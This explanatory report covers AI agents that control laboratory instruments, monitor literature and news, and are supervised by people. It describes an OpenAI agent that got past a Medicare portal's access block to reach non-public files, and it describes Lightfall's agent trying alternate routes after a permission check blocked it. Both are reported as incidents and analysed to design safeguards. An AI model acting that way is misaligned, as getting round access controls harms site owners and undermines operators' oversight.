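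Du and colleagues therefore treat a new lesson as a proposal. It includes the name of the scientist who taught it, the evidence and the conditions in which it applies. An expert reviews it before it enters shared memory, and staff can return to an earlier version. Du and colleagues also warn that an interpretation from a single logbook entry is not confirmed just because several agents repeat it, and that a remembered approval must not authorise a new action.

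An agent can also lose information within a single experiment. At the Bionanoprobe, another of the facility's instruments, a program that finds regions worth scanning keeps only the purpose of the experiment, the current settings and the last ten events, and gives these to the model instead of the whole conversation. This record survives a restart, but a warning from before the last ten events is lost unless the program also stored it as a setting or as part of the purpose.

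### Lightfall and Osprey

Lightfall, the control platform that Pandolfi and colleagues built, has been in testing since early 2026 at one beamline of the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley. Its agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In May, a scientist asked it to automatically scan a detector signal while two motors each moved between 0 and 5. The agent set up a program that takes ten initial measurements and then uses a statistical model to choose each further point.

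Pandolfi and colleagues place the agent and its tools outside the safety system. Device controllers and independent hardware interlocks must block dangerous commands, whoever sends them. The platform asks the operator to confirm large motor moves and destructive actions such as aborting a scan, but its developers regard these confirmations as a way to reduce mistakes rather than as the main protection.

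Limits in the controllers give people and agents the same protection, but they have to be complete. If a controller has no limit on travel, requiring confirmation for every move above 10 mm would not stop an agent from making ten moves of 9 mm. Du and colleagues also prefer limits in the controllers, but they want the tools to enforce any limits the controllers lack.

Lightfall's agent can also write new control panels while the system is running. One scientist requested a panel for moving samples between two vacuum chambers. The agent matched the scientist's names for the motors to the registered devices, marked one match as uncertain and got another wrong without flagging it. The scientist corrected both. If nobody had noticed, pressing a button could have moved a different motor from the one on the label without exceeding any limit.

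Later in that session, a permission check blocked the agent from renaming a label. The agent tried two other ways, which the checks also blocked, before it asked the user what to do. Pandolfi and colleagues do not consider this a model failure in the strong sense. The change was harmless, but the same persistence would be dangerous if the agent were trying to send a command to a motor, so permission checks have to block every way of carrying out a forbidden action.

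They collected about 10 to 20 panel requests in informal sessions, with a developer present to intervene. They report that routine requests usually succeeded on the first or second attempt, but give no error rate. They also acknowledge having no tested policy yet for when the agent may act unattended.

Osprey, built by Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, connects agents to the control systems of accelerators. Du and colleagues describe its use on the accelerator that supplies X-rays to all the beamlines at the Advanced Photon Source. This accelerator has a few million control channels and does not divide naturally into separate instruments, so a wrong command could affect every experiment at once.

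Most tasks there only require the agent to read data. The agent searched two years of records for beam position monitors that had stopped responding and identified the worst units for repair. It also triggered fast measurements to find the source of a 60 Hz beam movement, and one power supply showed an unusually strong signal. Staff have scheduled an inspection of that supply. To measure beam quality in the injector, an agent chooses the configuration and starts an existing routine, but does not write the steps of the scan.

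| | Photon Source beamlines | Lightfall | Osprey at the Photon Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection | Controllers and interlocks, with extra limits in the tools | Controllers and interlocks | A gate that checks each command against permitted channels and limits |
| What the agent may change | Settings and scans that its tools offer | Devices and scans that the user's login allows, and control panels | A few well-defined measurements |
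| Competing commands | One at a time through the queue server, but direct commands bypass it | Scans go through Bluesky's engine | No system yet for settling conflicts between agents |
| Status | Several systems in use, but no common catalogue of tools yet | Testing at one beamline | In use, mostly to read data |

All three designs keep device control separate from the model, record what the agent does and reuse tested procedures. They differ mainly in where they add limits and how much they let the agent change. Du and colleagues take the similarity between Osprey and the beamline systems as a sign that the principles apply widely, since different teams developed the systems independently. The similarity is reasonable evidence that the design is practical, but it does not show how often the design prevents accidents.

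### Night repairs and staffing

The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, mixes and heats powders to make new materials. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at night, the work stops and a graduate student receives an email and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. People also maintain the machines and choose the direction of research.

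Such alerts depend on the system detecting the fault. *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026) states that robots in most self-driving laboratories move without detecting errors as they happen.

How much a laboratory loses to breakdowns depends on repair time as well as reliability:

availability = average running time between stops / (average running time + average repair time).

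If a laboratory runs for 20 hours between faults and a student fixes each one in an hour, it is available 95% of the time. If each repair takes eight hours because nobody answers until morning, availability falls to 71%. Remote repair can therefore improve output without making the robots more reliable, but someone has to wake up at night to do it.

More robots also mean more alerts. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research* reports that about 50 scientists use more than 50 robots at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. If each of 50 robots needed help only once in 20 days, the laboratory would still average 2.5 interruptions a day.

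### Checking designs at Ginkgo

OpenAI and Ginkgo used GPT-5 to design experiments for Ginkgo's robots, aiming to make a green fluorescent protein more cheaply using cell machinery but no living cells. According to a company announcement on ManufacturingTomorrow, GPT-5 had internet access, data analysis software, earlier results and a preprint on the best existing method. It proposed a round of mixtures, analysed the measurements and designed the next round.

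The final mixture cut the cost of the protein by about 40% compared with a published benchmark from a Stanford laboratory. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports more than 36,000 mixtures in two months. Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) reports more than 30,000 experiments in six months and says the paper had not been peer reviewed. The company announcement also gives six months, so the two-month figure may cover only part of the project.

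One episode shows why designs need checking before robots run them. When GPT-5 got access to new ingredients, it tried to use as many as possible and set the amount of water below zero. According to Scientific American, people at Ginkgo noticed the problem and ran the experiments at a slightly larger total volume. Neither the magazine nor Michigan Public describes what software checks, if any, a design had to pass.

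Suppose the intended volume was 20 microlitres, but the other ingredients already came to 22, so the amount of water was given as −2. A program that checks only the total would accept this design, because 22 − 2 = 20. The program also has to check that no amount is negative. The mixture can be made at 22 microlitres without water, but every concentration is then about 9% lower than GPT-5 specified. If the log kept only the original design, the model would learn from the wrong concentrations in the next round.

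People could not have checked all 36,000 designs carefully, because even one minute each would take 600 hours. Ordinary code can check every volume, and people can look at unusual designs and a random sample of the rest.

Checks matter more when people outside the lab submit the designs. On March 2, 2026, Ginkgo opened a service that lets outside researchers send experiments to its robots, starting at $39 per run. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told Michigan Public that AI could let people with little scientific training run experiments with questionable goals. A check for negative volumes would not detect a harmful purpose, so the operator also has to assess what an experiment would make.

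### The A-Lab dispute

In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days of continuous operation. According to their abstract, software used computed predictions, published data and machine learning to plan the experiments and interpret the results. Other scientists soon challenged the interpretation.

The laboratory identified its products by *X-ray diffraction*. A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at certain angles, and the pattern of peaks depends on how its atoms are arranged. *Rietveld refinement* uses software to adjust a model of the crystal until the pattern calculated from it resembles the measured one. A good match shows that the model is consistent with the data, but another structure may fit equally well.

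The predicted compounds had each element in its own positions. In many real crystals, two elements share the same positions at random, which chemists call *compositional disorder*. Suppose that iron and cobalt either alternate in a simple crystal or mix at random. The alternating version has extra peaks, but the two metals scatter X-rays almost equally, roughly in proportion to their 26 and 27 electrons. Each extra peak is then only about

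((27 − 26) / (27 + 26))² ≈ 0.04%

as strong as an ordinary one, before other effects that depend on angle. A routine measurement would miss it, and software that tried only the alternating structure could report a new ordered compound when the powder was a known disordered one. With two metals that scatter very differently, the extra peaks would be strong, so their absence would count against the ordered structure.

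Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, first raised his objections to the A-Lab's results on social media. He told VentureBeat (*AI meets materials science*) that some of the models were completely different from the data. He and others then published a full reanalysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It found that two-thirds of the claimed successes were likely to be known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. According to Chemistry in Australia, the researchers concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

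Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had replied to Palgrave in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he supplied further data and argued that it confirmed the laboratory had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could refine the X-ray data better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. His reply defends the demonstration of automation but not a claim of novelty, which depends on what the powder was.

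The journal published a correction in 2026. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the correction upheld the original conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. With the number of targets revised to 57, the success rate falls from 71% to 63%. The correction also limits "new" to materials that were new to the prediction platform, which is a much weaker claim than new to science.

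The correction therefore supports the A-Lab's ability to make most of its targets, but not the popular account of robots discovering dozens of unknown materials. It does not fully settle the dispute, because the critics would not count a disordered product as the ordered compound the software predicted.

None of the criticism was about unsafe equipment. The laboratory could misidentify a product even if its robots heated every sample to the right temperature and spilled nothing. Operating limits and interlocks cannot detect such an error. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends confirming ambiguous products with an independent kind of measurement and reporting attempted, claimed and confirmed compounds separately.

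Later projects have also had trouble establishing novelty. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), researchers made the target in 7 of 16 samples and another crystal form of the target composition in two more. Three of these nine products were nearly identical to compounds that the Materials Project, a database of computed materials, already listed as made. Another three resembled entries in a database of known crystal structures. A published paper had already described making one of the remaining three. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) warns that researchers have to fit both ordered and disordered models, and that a compound missing from the structure database may still appear in the literature.

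Human review is practical when there are few results. For *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), which covers 240 syntheses, a diffraction specialist checked all the automatic identifications and compared them with alternative fits. A laboratory that makes thousands of samples could reserve this review for results it intends to publish as new, and check a random selection of the others.

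### Missing failure rates

Neither Du and colleagues nor Pandolfi and colleagues publish failure rates, hours of downtime or counts of near misses for their agents. The Scientific American and Michigan Public accounts of Ginkgo's work don't include these figures either. These sources can show which problems occur, but not how common they are, whether one design is safer than another, or whether agents make fewer mistakes than people on the same instrument.

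A report that an agent has caused no damage so far means little without the number of commands it has issued. By the 3/*p* rule given earlier, 300 commands without damage rule out only damage rates above about 1 in 100 commands.

Counts of near misses need similar context. Twenty refused commands in a month could come from a careless agent, a busy one or an unusually strict set of limits. If laboratories published only their refusal counts, the one with the best detection might look the most dangerous. Du and colleagues similarly note that a sample of incidents found by searching old records does not establish a failure rate for a whole facility.

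The recommended logs could supply much of the missing information. Facilities could publish the number of commands, hours of operation, refusals by cause, human interventions, repair times and damage. They would also need to count results they later withdraw or correct, because a record of jams and spills would not include cases like the A-Lab's four inconclusive compounds.

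## Observation of information monitoring in real use

Controlled tests of literature agents use sources that don't change during the test. In ordinary use, stories develop overnight, people post false papers, and nobody has a list of right answers. To know how well its monitoring agent works, a team has to record how many items arrived, how many relevant ones the agent found, how many false alarms it raised, how many hours people spent on it, and how long the observation lasted. Published accounts can leave out much of this. The public broadcasters' large audit of AI answers about news measured errors but not missed stories, and a review system designed for daily updates has results only for a fixed collection of papers.

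### A review system with people at two points

Wei and colleagues designed LR-Robot, the literature-review system mentioned earlier, to keep a review up to date. A language model divides the review into tasks and drafts instructions for each one. A researcher approves or rewrites the instructions, then checks the results on a sample of papers. The system then applies the instructions to the whole collection, stores the resulting labels in a database and adds new papers every day. Other people can then ask questions, which a model answers from the stored labels.

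In the trial on option pricing, the first task was to decide whether a paper develops or compares pricing models. The researchers told the model to answer "no" for papers mainly about other matters, such as credit risk. They labelled 1,000 randomly chosen papers by hand and ran five models on them, three times each. DeepSeek R1 was the most accurate, at 84%. The researchers chose Gemini Flash 2.0, which reached 83%, because it gave the same answer on all three runs for 95% of the papers, against 89% for DeepSeek R1. If Gemini's error rate was the same on the full collection, it misclassified about 2,000 of the 11,916 papers.

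The sample may not have represented the full collection well. A model classed 41.7% of the sample as relevant, but 49.9% of the collection. Wei and colleagues describe these shares as close, but with a random sample of 1,000, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about three percentage points. This gap is about eight points, or roughly 970 papers. The two figures may come from different models or versions of the instructions. Any team can make this comparison without labelling more papers, and a large gap is a good reason to stop and look for the cause.

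Results were worse on harder questions. When Gemini Flash 2.0 sorted papers by the mathematical approach they used, only 55% of the labels it assigned matched a human label, although it was again consistent across runs for about 95% of papers. A user who asks the finished system which approaches are most popular gets a chart or summary based on those labels and may never see them.

Most of the human work comes before the system starts running. At one minute per paper, labelling the sample would take about 17 hours. The trial's data end on April 2, 2025, and Wei and colleagues report no results from daily updating, so their paper does not show whether the accuracy lasts as the literature changes.

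It would help if a person labelled 100 randomly chosen new papers each month and investigated whenever the model got 76 or fewer right. If accuracy fell from 83% to 73%, this check would have a nearly 80% chance of detecting the fall in the first month. If accuracy stayed at 83%, it would give a false alarm about once every two years. The labelling would take less than two hours a month at the same speed.

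### The broadcasters' audit of AI answers about news

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to audit AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They used 30 shared questions that audiences had asked, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and began each with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The assistants answered in late May and early June 2025.

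Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and commentary that the assistant had added. They rated each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and at least a minor one in 81%. The most common significant issues were with sourcing (31% of answers), accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%), and some answers had more than one.

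| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini raised the averages a great deal. Without it, about 34% of answers had a significant issue and 18% had a significant sourcing issue. An answer with a sourcing issue could still be correct, because journalists counted answers that gave no sources as well as claims that the cited page did not support. The assistants differed much less in accuracy, and each had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of its answers. Someone who switched from Gemini to another assistant would have found the answers easier to check but would have met about as many factual errors.

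The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome because they were judging how assistants used their own journalism, and they want AI companies to link to it more prominently. Asking an assistant to prefer one broadcaster's site may also have made sourcing harder when that site had little on the subject.

Quotation errors leave little room for such doubts, though. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity gave two quotations that the cited articles did not contain and reworded a third. Searching the cited pages for the quoted text would have exposed all three errors. Tools have since become more reliable at copying quotations, at least when they are given the documents, as they were in the Spanish plume test, where the quotations were nearly perfect.

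The audit covered single questions, but many people want a scheduled digest. If each digest had ten items, and each item had an independent 20% chance of a significant accuracy problem, 89% of digests would contain at least one such problem. Real errors would probably cluster in difficult stories, so more digests would be free of them, but some could contain several.

### Stories that change

The assistants had most trouble with stories that were still developing or open to interpretation. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, 47% of answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, and 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The earthquake question has a factual answer, but it had changed repeatedly as rescuers found more victims.

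Old information caused many of the mistakes. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May three assistants still named him as pope. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Copilot also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account.

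This is a serious weakness for a monitoring agent, whose main job is to report what has changed. The harness can store the publication date with every claim and reject old articles as evidence of the current situation. That rule would have prevented the vaccine error but not Copilot's answer about the pope, because the assistant had the right date and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

The assistants also almost never declined to answer, refusing 17 times across the 3,113 shared and local questions (0.5%). A monitoring agent needs a standard way to report that no reliable figure exists yet, because that is sometimes the best report on a developing story.

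The results had improved since the BBC's earlier round, which used answers from December 2024. For the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% (of 362) to 37% (of 237), a drop unlikely to be due to chance alone. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. The comparison may understate the improvement, because the BBC used paid versions of several assistants in the first round and free versions in the second.

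These assistants are now well out of date (ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash), so the percentages are not a reliable estimate of how often current systems fail. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

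Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reports that a Polish readership organisation repeated the audit and presented similar results in January 2026. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a real-time audit of six commercial chatbots on emerging news. The audit found large differences between regions and a sharp drop in accuracy when prompts were imperfect. A user in a conversation can notice a strange answer and rephrase the question, but a scheduled assistant sends the same prompt every morning, so one badly worded instruction can spoil its reports for months.

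Operators cannot rely on readers to catch the errors. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* summarises a 2026 survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre, in which 10% of people used chatbots for news each week. Only 4% of respondents in 27 markets always or often clicked through from chatbots to the sources, compared with 19% from search engines. The 4% appears to include people who never use chatbots, so the share among users could be much higher. Still, an agent's operator should assume that many readers will see only the summary.

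### Drug side effects and disease outbreaks

A missed item can do far more harm in medicine than in a news digest. Drug companies search the literature for reports of patients their products may have injured, partly because regulators require it. Public-health agencies scan news and other online reports for signs of an outbreak. Neither the LR-Robot trial nor the broadcasters' audit measured similar tasks, so their results can't be used to estimate recall, false alarms or workload in either field.

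When an agent monitors reports of drug side effects, its average recall matters less than whether it misses related reports together. Suppose the agent finds 95% of reports of rare reactions, and doctors publish three reports of the same one. If its misses are independent, it has a 1 in 8,000 chance of missing all three. But if all three appear in a journal that blocks the agent, or in a language its search terms do not cover, it will miss them all. A drug-safety team should therefore measure recall separately for each language, publisher and type of report.

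For outbreaks, the team also has to measure delay, because an agent that reports every outbreak has perfect recall even if each alert arrives three weeks after the first local news story. The team should record the date of the earliest available report, the date of the alert and the date a person read it. News assistants had trouble with the earthquake's death toll, and officials revise case counts in much the same way, so case counts probably need special care. An alert should give the date and source of every count.

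False alarms are also hard to define in this field. If an agent reports a rumour of unexplained deaths and investigators find an ordinary cause, the alert may still have been useful. Counting it as an error would encourage the team to raise the threshold and wait for confirmation, which defeats the purpose of early warning. The team would learn more by recording whether the report existed, whether it deserved investigation and whether the outbreak was real.

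Serious outbreaks are rare, so even a long period of observation may provide little evidence of an agent's reliability. If a region has ten in a year and the agent detects all of them, its true recall could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of 95% recall would require detecting 59 out of 59, which would take nearly six years. The laboratory would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Replaying old news is faster, but a model trained after an outbreak may have been trained on data that shows which reports turned out to matter.

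### The disease that did not exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested how AI systems treat false medical information by inventing a disease called bixonimania. She had been teaching students where language models get their data, as she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026), two blog posts about the disease appeared on March 15, 2024, followed by two preprints on April 26 and May 6. The lead author was fictitious, and one preprint thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy", from *Star Trek*.

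Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that Microsoft's Copilot was describing the condition as early as April 2024. At most one of the two preprints was online by then, so the blog posts may have been enough for Copilot to pick up the claim. Osmanovic Thunström said on a podcast cited by the magazine that she had not expected AI systems to take preprints so seriously, because almost anyone can post one.

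*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at a medical institute in India made the same mistake. They cited the preprints as real evidence in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted it. Before the retraction, an agent searching for confirmation could have found two blog posts, two preprints and a peer-reviewed article, all based on one person's invention.

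The experiment shows what can go wrong if a monitor accepts a claim because it is online and looks like a medical paper. Searching for more pages does not solve this problem, because the monitor has to count original sources instead of pages, as with the rewritten press releases described earlier. It should also check whether anyone else has observed the disease in patients.

Discarding every claim with a single source would be a mistake, though, because a real new disease or side effect may also first appear in one preprint by an unfamiliar author. A better alert would include the claim and its status: one preprint, no peer review, no independent cases and an author the agent could not identify. A person can then decide whether to investigate.

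The preprint server has taken down both papers, but an agent that read them in 2024 could still have the disease in its notes if it does not revisit old sources.

The experiment used one invented disease, and the published accounts give examples of chatbot answers rather than an error rate. The early answers also came from 2024 models. The experiment therefore shows that false papers can pass into AI answers, but not how often they do so today. The obvious jokes in the papers make the failure look worse, because a careful reader would have noticed them, but they also make the papers easier to detect than a fake written to deceive.

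The hidden instructions in web pages described earlier are a separate danger.

### The Medicare portal

A monitoring agent can cause harm through the way it gathers information, even if its report is correct. In June 2026, OpenAI had an internal agent research public spending on medicine. The agent visited an Australian government portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance. When the portal blocked certain information, the agent bypassed the restriction and accessed non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

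OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company described the information involved as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and acknowledged that its models had taken actions the company did not intend. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

The delay was more serious. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government later gave to parliament.

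| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
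| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| September 24 | The government announces it | 97 |

Some accounts date the access to June 18, which was still the date in California.

OpenAI discovered the incident only when it reviewed the records of billions of past agent runs. The Australian government had not detected it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will examine why. OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public nearly a month after recording the incident internally. The agency checked that inbox once a day, so the message went unread for about 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company for the delay.

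Some of the usual protections for a monitoring agent would not have helped. A list of permitted websites would probably have included the portal, since researchers use it for this kind of question. A heartbeat would have shown the agent running normally. Read-only access is also weaker than it sounds if the agent can send any request to a website, so the harness has to limit the kinds of request as well as the sites.

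Ordinary code should also count each refusal. After a site refuses access, the agent could look for the same statistics in another public source, but it would need a person's approval to try another way into the same site. Lightfall's agent showed similar persistence, on a much smaller scale, when it tried to rename a label. Some refusals are only temporary faults, so this rule would occasionally keep a team from information it was entitled to read. But someone would learn of the first refusal the same day, rather than finding it later in a search of old logs.

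The case does not show how often agents exceed their authority. OpenAI has not published a rate, and reviewers of old records can find only the kinds of behaviour they look for. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a commercial monitoring service might behave better. But its task was ordinary, and a team that lets an agent gather statistics from the open web should know in advance whom to call at an affected organisation.

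## Studies of the people who supervise agents

Many of the safeguards described so far end with a person's yes-or-no decision. People supervise agents at three stages. Before an action, someone at an approval gate permits or refuses a command. During a run, someone watches and steps in if it goes wrong. Afterwards, someone reads a summary and decides whether to rely on it.

People can fail at all three because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends without checking it. *Complacency* is a related tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained both by how people divide their attention. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a scientist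 approves a bad command. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Omission is the main danger for someone watching a run, while someone reading a summary can make both kinds of error.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

The most relevant recent experiments involve doctors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how people review an answer that comes with sources, as a monitoring agent's reader also does. Their agent, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers dermatology questions with citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

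Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across the 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

They were much less successful at catching CORA's mistakes. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 decisions. The physicians were right in 48 of these (52%) when working alone, but in only 31 (34%) after they saw CORA's answer. The counts also imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians did worse with its help than if they had accepted every answer.

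Citations strongly influenced whether physicians changed their answers. When physicians had the right answer and then saw a wrong one from CORA, they kept their own in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of its sources supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. When CORA was right and physicians had been wrong, they adopted its answer in 77% of cases with a source they judged supportive and in 34% without one.

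Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random. A physician who was already leaning towards CORA's answer may have judged its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The groups of 23 and 25 were also small. Still, the result suggests a risk for monitoring agents that link each claim to a passage. The links make checking easier, but a passage that only seems to support a false claim may lead the reader to stop doubting it.

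In an experiment with pathologists, AI advice spoiled more right judgements than it corrected wrong ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 AI-supported estimates of the share of tumour cells in a sample. In 67 of them, the expert followed the AI's advice and moved their estimate across a 25% threshold, which corrected 29 wrong judgements and spoiled 38 right ones. The paper therefore gives an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560), but the 560 estimates include all the cases in which the advice was correct. If the advice had been wrong in 140 cases, for example, the rate for wrong advice would be 27%. Time pressure did not change how often experts gave in to wrong advice, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. These figures are only descriptive, because filtering left too little data for the planned statistical tests.

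*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials. In one by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In their 2025 trial of patient management, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared doctors who saw the AI's opinion first with doctors who saw it second. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

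*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that did not find it all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find it in such experts found much weaker evidence of it. This is encouraging for laboratories, where the supervisor usually wants the experiment to succeed, although the dermatologists were also answering questions in their own field.

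Explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, according to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task alone. For example, a scientist can't easily test the reason given in the approval request "move the stage to 40 mm to centre the sample". A camera image with the planned path drawn on it is easier to check.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. CORA's users had to decide first, so someone who reads an agent's summary before deciding may catch even fewer errors than CORA's users did.

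No one in these clinical experiments had to approve a machine's movement or watch a run for hours, and each dermatologist made only 16 decisions. Someone at an approval gate may face hundreds of requests, nearly all harmless, and begin to approve them without reading them, which is called *approval fatigue*.

### How often people approve and interrupt

The largest body of data on approvals comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can choose to have every action approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions in more than 40%.

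More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, stopping it in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets the increase in interruptions as users changing strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder puts more weight on how small it was compared with the increase in the agent's freedom.

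The data are not enough to tell whether experienced users supervise better, because they do not include the number of errors users missed. Many interruptions had nothing to do with danger. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who distrust it may stop using it long before their 750th session.

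Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by other companies' agents. People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, so they supervised least closely where mistakes were probably hardest to see. Claude Code partly made up for this by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it, but nobody checked whether it asked at the right moments.

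These percentages are not reliable estimates for laboratories. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Only 0.8% of all calls appeared irreversible, but the share would be much higher for an instrument agent that uses up samples. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones. One group of calls involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory. Claude rated this group's average risk at 4.8 out of 10 and its autonomy at 2.9. Another group, in which agents monitored email and alerted people to urgent messages, scored 1.7 for risk and 7.5 for autonomy.

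The general pattern probably carries over to scientific instruments. People who have approved hundreds of harmless requests will want to stop having to approve each one, whether the requests concern files or motors. But half of all Claude Code turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a programmer soon sees what the agent has done. A laboratory run can last all night. A visiting group at a synchrotron may also have only a few days with the agent, too little time to learn when to interrupt it.

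Interrupting also doesn't help when a mistake happens too fast for a person to react. In the earlier example, the stage starts 5 mm from the detector and moves at 2 mm per second, so a person has 2.5 seconds to notice the movement, understand it and press the button.

### What control rooms learned about alarms

Operators of refineries and power stations faced a similar problem long before language models. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) describes an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. An *alarm flood* begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

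Energy Institute (2011) compared actual alarm rates with recommendations from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment.

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Peak alarms in 10 minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |
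| Share with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

At the peak rate for power stations, an operator would have less than two seconds for each alarm. The priority labels did not help much, because a third of all alarms had the same label, too many for it to be useful.

The recommended rates are guidelines rather than fixed limits of human attention, and other guidance is looser. In one table, Emerson, which sells control systems, gives a typical target of fewer than 288 alarms a day per operator and recommends action above 432 a day, or above three in ten minutes. EEMUA has since revised its guide and published the fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, in November 2024.

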